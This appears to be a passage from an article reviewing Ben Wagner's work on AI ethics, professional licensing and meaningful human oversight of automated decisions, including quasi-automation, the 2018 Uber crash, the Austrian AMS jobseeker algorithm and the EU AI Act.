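The best-known reply to this kind of criticism is Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). Bietti accepts that companies misuse ethical language, but argues that their critics have begun to treat ethics as if it consisted of ethics boards and self-governance schemes, and then dismiss the whole subject. She calls this mistake "ethics bashing". She sees moral philosophy as a way of examining any policy, including self-regulation, and says that people who condemn a corporate ethics board are themselves making a moral argument.

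In the longer 2021 version, Bietti cites Wagner as a source for "ethics washing" but does not count him among the ethics bashers. Her examples of bashers are Philip Alston, a human rights expert who joked that he wanted to "strangle ethics", and Paul Nemitz, who asked which problems of AI could safely be left to ethics and which needed enforceable, democratic law. She thinks Nemitz's question separates ethics from law too sharply, because judges and legislators make moral judgements whenever they interpret or write law.

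Wagner grants ethics a role, so the general charge does not apply to him. But he writes that ethics is "distinct from the law and human rights", which is close to the separation that Bietti rejects.

This disagreement matters little in practice, since Bietti also wants effective laws and outside checks on companies. Her argument also doesn't remove the practical difference between law and guidelines. A patient can sue under a statute but not under a company's principles, whatever one believes about the moral foundations of law.

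Bietti's criticism does expose a gap in Wagner's six criteria, which are mostly about procedure. She gives the example of a facial recognition system that identifies white people more accurately than black people. An ethics board may get the company to correct the error but have no power to ask the most important moral question, which is whether the police should use the system at all. Such a board could still pass most of Wagner's test by consulting everyone, publishing its reasons and respecting existing law.

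### From criteria to professions

In their joint article, Wagner and Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics at Birmingham, agree with Bietti on much of this. They define ethics as the open question of how we should live, and want it to be the law's "critical best friend". They repeat the earlier complaint that Brussels's draft guidelines of December 2018 had reduced fundamental rights to principles such as "do good" and "do no harm", from which nobody could reconstruct freedom of expression.

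Delacroix and Wagner take British medicine as their model. Under the Bolam test, which dates from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts the practice as proper. Critics considered this an abdication by the courts, and judges have since narrowed the test. The profession also changed its own guidance. Until 1995 the General Medical Council mainly listed the kinds of misconduct for which doctors could lose their registration. It then began to set out what good practice requires. Delacroix and Wagner want computing to develop the same way, with professional bodies that work out standards with the public, under laws that set limits and back up the standards.

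Professional ethics codes are harder to enforce in computing than in medicine, because a doctor needs registration to practise but a programmer can work without belonging to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The ACM's code also leaves it unclear whether the association would expel a member who broke it. The article therefore discusses licensing and Quebec's Bill 29 of June 2019, which would have brought computing under the province's rules for engineers. A coalition that included Microsoft and the AI company Element AI opposed the licence and proposed certifying "critical software" instead.

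Delacroix and Wagner agreed that the bill was far too broad, since it could have covered almost any computer system. They would start with a few high-risk uses, such as data-intensive technology for election campaigns, and extend the list slowly. They liked Quebec's disciplinary councils, which operate under rules set by law. This seems a sensible compromise, but it depends mostly on the state, because professional ethics has force only once the law requires a licence. Wagner pursued the subject in a 2023 paper with Andy Sanchez on engineering disasters and licensing.

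Binding rules do not guarantee much by themselves either, as Wagner found when he studied people who have to apply them. *Paper vs. practice* (2022), a qualitative study by Isabelle Fest, Maranke Wieringa and Wagner, compared data professionals in Dutch municipalities with those in the Netherlands Police. The researchers chose the public sector because officials usually face higher standards. They found a wide gap between legal and ethical frameworks and daily work. One participant knew they were supposed to be accountable but asked, "yes but how?"

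The frameworks did influence decisions, but subtly and implicitly. An editorial in the same journal, *Responsible and accountable data science*, attributes part of the gap to the frameworks' impracticality. Fest and her co-authors recommend relying less on principles, dealing with the main issues throughout a project, and providing more training, including for colleagues who are not data specialists. Two cases from one country cannot show how common the problem is, and interviews or observation are a poor way to measure a subtle influence. Still, the result complicates a simple reading of the 2018 chapter, because the gap affected legal rules as well as ethical ones.

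At a panel organised by the Austrian science ministry in spring 2026, Wagner spoke about making regulation attractive. According to TU Wien Informatics' *Science Talk with Julia Neidhardt* (2026), he pointed out that people used to discuss storing data in Europe purely as a matter of human rights, and now discuss it mainly in terms of defence and security. He thought ethical and human rights obligations could go together with economic needs. European infrastructure costs money and serves only a European market, but he expects dependence on others to cost more in the long run.

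In Canada he had asked politicians to give up a little growth for the sake of rights. The newer argument will probably persuade more finance ministers, but it is less reliable. A government that wants data stored in Europe for security reasons may also want to read it, and then the two aims conflict. Besides regulation, Wagner called for engineers to have a much more interdisciplinary education focused on social responsibility, and the Dutch study suggests that their managers and colleagues need it too.

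## Research on human oversight of automated decisions

Officials cannot act on their training if their organisation gives them no real chance to overrule a computer. Wagner first worked on this problem as rapporteur for a study of algorithms by a Council of Europe expert committee.

### The Council of Europe study

Wagner worked with others on the Council of Europe's *Algorithms and Human Rights* (2018). He submitted drafts of the last two parts at the end of August 2017, according to a Council of Europe meeting report. The other members then asked for changes and decided that the study should end with concrete proposals for governments.

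The study's best-known claim is that "important elements (such as discretion)" of decision-making cannot be automated, and that organisations often lose them when a machine takes over. Discretion includes recognising when a rule covers a case but doesn't suit it. For example, an official may excuse a jobseeker who missed an appointment because their child was in hospital. The study attributes this ability to tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot write down.

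The claim is less convincing as a statement about technology now that a language model can read the jobseeker's letter and argue for an exception. It is stronger as a claim about authority, because an official can have the legal power to make the exception and can be held responsible for it afterwards. The study described human and machine decisions as different, with different kinds of error, and did not claim that people decide better.

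The study made nine recommendations. It said that public bodies should take responsibility for decisions they base on algorithms, assess how the algorithms affect human rights before using them, and make sure that people can get redress. It also called for certification and audits, an idea Wagner later pursued for online platforms. The study recommended that states not require internet companies to use automated tools to monitor everything their users post.

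The committee thought "regulatory restraint" on binding rules was right for the time being and preferred to start with transparency and accountability. This fits poorly with Wagner's complaint, published the same year, that the European Commission's approach to AI was too soft. He may have changed his mind, or the other members may have been more cautious than he was.

The committee also observed that a person who formally makes a decision may only "rubber stamp" what an algorithm has prepared, for lack of time, context or skills. That person can't give reasons for the decision, which leaves others little basis for challenging it. Wagner's next article on the subject was about this problem.

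### Quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, defined quasi-automation as including humans "as a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise completely automated system. Experts often recommend keeping a "human in the loop", a person who checks or makes decisions within an automated process. Wagner agreed that this person can protect human rights, but only if they have a real decision to make. He used three cases to show how this safeguard can fail.

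His first case is the self-driving car whose driver must take over in an emergency. Studies from 2014 to 2017 found that drivers needed around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. Wagner concluded that the driver was there partly to reassure the public and to take the blame. The figures apply to the partly automated cars of that time and to people without special training, not to driverless taxis, which have no driver to take over. Drivers can also brake much sooner than they can regain full control, so the figures do not prove that an attentive driver would be useless.

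Wagner's second case concerns police who search airline passengers. An algorithm combines booking records with other data, such as social media posts, and estimates how likely each passenger is to belong to a certain group of criminals. The police choose the probability above which they want to check someone. In theory an officer can ignore the algorithm's suggestion, but Wagner thought this very unlikely.

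The third case is Facebook's content moderation. Software decides which posts reach a moderator, using factors such as the number and urgency of complaints and any media coverage. Poorly paid contract workers then have a few seconds for each post, and another algorithm checks their answers for consistency. Wagner suspected that Facebook employed these workers partly to give the impression that humans were deciding.

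This is the least convincing of the three. Wagner conceded that moderators may do work that software could not yet do, in which case their decisions affected what stayed online. The moderators had far too little time and little influence over the rules, but that is a different problem from approving whatever a machine suggests.

Wagner proposed seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. The table applies them to the border case, which he did not work through point by point.

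| Criterion | Sign of quasi-automation | Passenger searches |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The person has little time for the task | A border guard has about 12 seconds per traveller |
| Qualification | The person lacks the skills for the task | Unknown whether officers learn to interpret risk scores |
| Liability | The person bears heavy liability for failures | Officers are personally liable, developers are not |
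| Support | The person gets little psychological or other help | Unknown |
| Adaptation | The person has to adapt to the system | Some officers can adjust the algorithm, but those doing the searches follow it |
| Information | The person lacks relevant information | Unclear whether officers see the reasons for a match |
| Agency | The person cannot change the result or rarely does | Officers can refuse in theory but hardly ever do |

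The 12-second figure comes from Frontex, the EU's border agency, and refers to the time officers have to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Wagner inferred that officers were unlikely to get much longer to assess a computer's suggestion. This inference is weak because police can analyse booking records before the plane lands.

The agency criterion provides better evidence, less because of haste than because each search also tests a police hypothesis about who is likely to be a criminal. The police need to know about wrong guesses as well as right ones, so an officer who skipped the unpromising passengers would spoil the test. Wagner relied partly on conversations with people who knew these systems, so his account is plausible but hard to check. The case is probably quasi-automation, though three of the seven criteria remain open.

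The criteria have no thresholds or weights. Wagner wrote that less time makes quasi-automation "more likely", but he did not say how little is too little, or whether good training can make up for a lack of time. A regulator could use the criteria to decide what to ask a company, but would need more than them to prove a violation.

The liability criterion is also odd on its own, because heavy liability is suspicious only when the person who bears it has little control. Surgeons bear heavy liability and have a great deal of control, and Wagner wanted people with more agency to accept more liability.

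A bigger problem with the agency criterion is that a reviewer may rarely disagree with the machine because it is usually right. Wagner wanted reviewers to change the machine's decisions "on a regular basis", but if a system gets 1% of its yes-or-no decisions wrong, a perfect reviewer would overrule ten of 1,000 decisions and look almost as passive as someone who approves everything. A reviewer who overruled 100 of the 1,000 at random would look much more independent, but would on average correct one error and create 99 new ones.

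Wagner's list partly answers this, because frequent agreement is only one of its seven signs. A reviewer with enough time, training and information does not become a rubber stamp just because the machine performs well. It would still be better to measure whether reviewers notice mistakes. An employer could add cases with known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewer catches.

### Binary liability and the legal gap

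Wagner also criticised "binary liability", the assumption that either the human or the machine must be at fault. He thought this unsuitable for socio-technical systems, in which both contribute to a decision. If only the person is liable, the organisation has little reason to change the machine, and the same mistake can happen again.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that fits this argument. In March 2018 an Uber car in self-driving mode hit and killed a pedestrian crossing the road. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but misclassified them for the next 4.1 seconds and warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before the collision. The driver, an Uber employee, had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone. The driver was held criminally liable.

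It seems fair to blame both the driver and Uber. A driver who was watching the road would have had a few seconds to brake. But Uber expected the driver to sit with hands hovering above the wheel, and by then the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring any action. A company can predict that people's attention will lapse under those conditions.

Wagner pointed to aviation as a better model. A 2014 EU regulation on reporting safety incidents calls for a "just culture", in which pilots and other front-line staff are not punished for mistakes that match their training and experience. The protection does not cover gross negligence or deliberate violations. Some courts have also focused on the organisation's liability. This is more practical than Wagner's broader suggestion that technical systems share responsibility, because a machine cannot pay damages and someone would still have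 to divide them between the operator, the employer and the manufacturer.

The assumption also creates a gap in data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bars organisations from fully automating decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company that has an employee approve every result can argue that the decision is no longer fully automated. The person affected may then lose the special safeguards, including any right to an explanation. Wagner therefore wanted the rules for full automation to cover quasi-automation as well. He hoped employers would respond by giving reviewers more time and training, which would also improve their working conditions, a subject his Delft lab now studies.

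European data protection authorities had anticipated the problem. In their joint guidelines of 2017, they required oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and wanted it done by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Wagner quoted these guidelines and used part of them in his agency criterion. The gap in the written guidance was therefore narrower than his article sometimes suggests, but it was still uncertain what courts would accept as meaningful.

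Chiodo and colleagues approach that question through computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. They use the idea of an oracle machine, a computer that can pause and put a question to an outside source, in this case a person. A question counts as "real" only if the person's answers can lead to different sets of possible results, not counting the option of stopping the machine.

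This gives them three main designs. In "trivial monitoring", the person answers no real questions and can only let the machine finish or stop it. In an "endpoint action", the person answers one real question at the end, and that answer is the result. In an "involved interaction", the person answers more than one, possibly with no fixed limit. For example, a navigation system may propose one route for the driver to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or plan the trip with the driver, starting with the departure time.

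The classification shows what power a person has by design, whereas Wagner's criteria help show whether the person can use it. A border officer who may decide whether to search someone has an endpoint action by design, but if the officer always follows the system's suggestion, the result is the same as with no officer.

Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics also leaves out human limits. Answering 20 yes-or-no questions can be computationally equivalent to choosing from a list of 2^20, or 1,048,576, options, but only the first is feasible for a person. They therefore add a list of ways oversight fails, which is much like Wagner's and includes too little time to react, poor training and too little power to intervene.

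Chiodo and colleagues generally prefer involved interaction because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. But after a long exchange, it is hard to tell whose contribution caused the harm. They call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable. That is probably too strong, since good records should at least reduce it, but the trade-off does complicate Wagner's wish to match liability to agency.

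They suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos cases. Some workers had inhaled asbestos at several companies, and nobody could prove which one had caused their cancer. The courts made each employer liable in proportion to the worker's exposure there. This avoids choosing between full liability and none, but there is no equally simple way to measure how much a person and an AI system each contributed to a decision.

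### The Austrian jobseeker algorithm

The Austrian courts had to decide what counts as meaningful oversight in a case about an algorithm of the AMS, Austria's public employment service. Wagner had already published an article about the algorithm in the law journal *juridikum* in 2020, with Paola Lopez, Florian Cech, Gabriel Grill and Marie-Therese Sekwenz. According to its title in IT:U's list, the article dealt with transparency, responsibility and discrimination.

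The system used ten characteristics, including age, gender, education, health, care duties and the regional labour market, to estimate a jobseeker's chances of finding work. It then assigned the person to a group with high, medium or low chances. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the low group could still use 90–95% of the support measures, but not expensive specialised training. The AMS wanted to spend most on the medium group, which it expected to benefit most.

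Discrimination was a central issue in the wider debate. In *Können Algorithmen diskriminieren?*, Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann (2018) pointed out that the algorithm lowered all women's scores. A deduction that moved a woman from the high group to the middle one could bring her more help, but one that moved her from the middle group to the low one could deprive her of a training course. The lower scores may reflect a labour market that treats women worse, but it is much harder to justify using them to refuse someone training.

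Cech and Grill also worked on a separate study of the system, *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020). *AMS algorithm*, an Austrian Academy of Sciences page about a project involving both researchers, recommends anti-discrimination measures and enough transparency for outsiders to evaluate such systems. It also recommends giving jobseekers rights of access and objection, and teaching advisers new skills.

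The AMS began a pilot at the end of 2018 and planned to introduce the system nationwide in January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned it, arguing that it lacked a legal basis and amounted to prohibited automated decision-making. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS that December, but in December 2023 a higher court overturned the judgment and sent the case back.

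By then the European Court of Justice had ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the score plays a decisive role in what somebody else decides, such as whether to grant a loan. This closes part of the gap that Wagner described, because a company cannot escape the rules by having another person act on the score. Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since applied the same reasoning to credit reports. But it confirmed that the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions exists only if there is such a decision, so a company still doesn't have to provide that information if a person really decides.

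On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. PPC Land reports that the court found advisers played a substantive part. They interviewed jobseekers before assessing them, had training in factors that the algorithm ignored, such as motivation and debts, and could see an explanation of the result. They could correct the result, and the system could not reverse their corrections. The AMS monitored how often advisers made changes so that it could intervene if they accepted every result.

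These safeguards correspond closely to Wagner's criteria on qualification, information and agency, but they are weak evidence because they mostly show what advisers were supposed to do. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendation, but the court saw no indications of this happening against the AMS's clear instructions. Figures on how often advisers overruled the system, and in which cases, would have been more persuasive. The finding also does not settle whether the scores were fair to women.

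The AMS's court victory came too late to save the project. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the ban had forced the AMS to delete everything connected with the system in autumn 2020, losing almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million. The deletion also makes it difficult to study the advisers' behaviour now. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use, but the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, has ruled out reviving it. He said one would probably use AI today instead of the regression calculations of that time.

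### The 2025 editorial and the AI Act

Wagner returned to the subject as an editor of a collection of articles. Its introduction, *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025), repeats his earlier demand that human input be meaningful. It raises the questions of what options, information and time a reviewer gets and who is liable for the result, but still sets no minimum standards. Johanne Kübler wrote the first draft, and Wagner helped develop the idea and edited the text.

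The collection suggests that such standards are hard to write. Salvini and others examine social care, aviation and driver monitoring, and find that human oversight is neither easy to define nor well implemented. Haitsma returns to Wagner's case of border security, analysing a 2022 judgment of the European Court of Justice on algorithmic profiling. The judges had trouble assessing the risks and specifying clear safeguards.

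The editorial calls for moving from simple "human approval" to closer collaboration, in which people and machines make up for each other's weaknesses. Chiodo and colleagues recommend something similar. Wagner and colleagues also write that by the mid-2010s researchers increasingly recognised such combinations as the most effective systems. They cite no comparison to support this, and it cannot be true of every task. If a machine is more accurate than its reviewer, the reviewer's changes may make the results worse. An employer can still have good reasons to involve a person, such as having someone to hear appeals, but should not then justify it by promising better accuracy.

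EU law has also moved towards requiring real oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Chiodo and colleagues think this wording rules out trivial monitoring, but criticise the Act for not indicating which design would be good enough. The requirement improves on a law that applies only when no human is involved, because it also covers systems with human involvement.

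Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so an organisation first has to classify its own. Hilmy Hanif, Wagner and several colleagues developed a decision tree to do this. IT:U lists a first paper, *Tough decisions?*, from 2023, when the Act was still a draft, and a longer one, *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, from 2024.

The Austrian algorithm would be a good test for any such tool. Employment is one of the Act's high-risk areas. But the AMS used regression, which Kopf contrasted with AI, so an operator would first have to establish whether the Act covers the system. If it does, and the system is high-risk, the operator would still have to work out how much time an adviser needs for each jobseeker.
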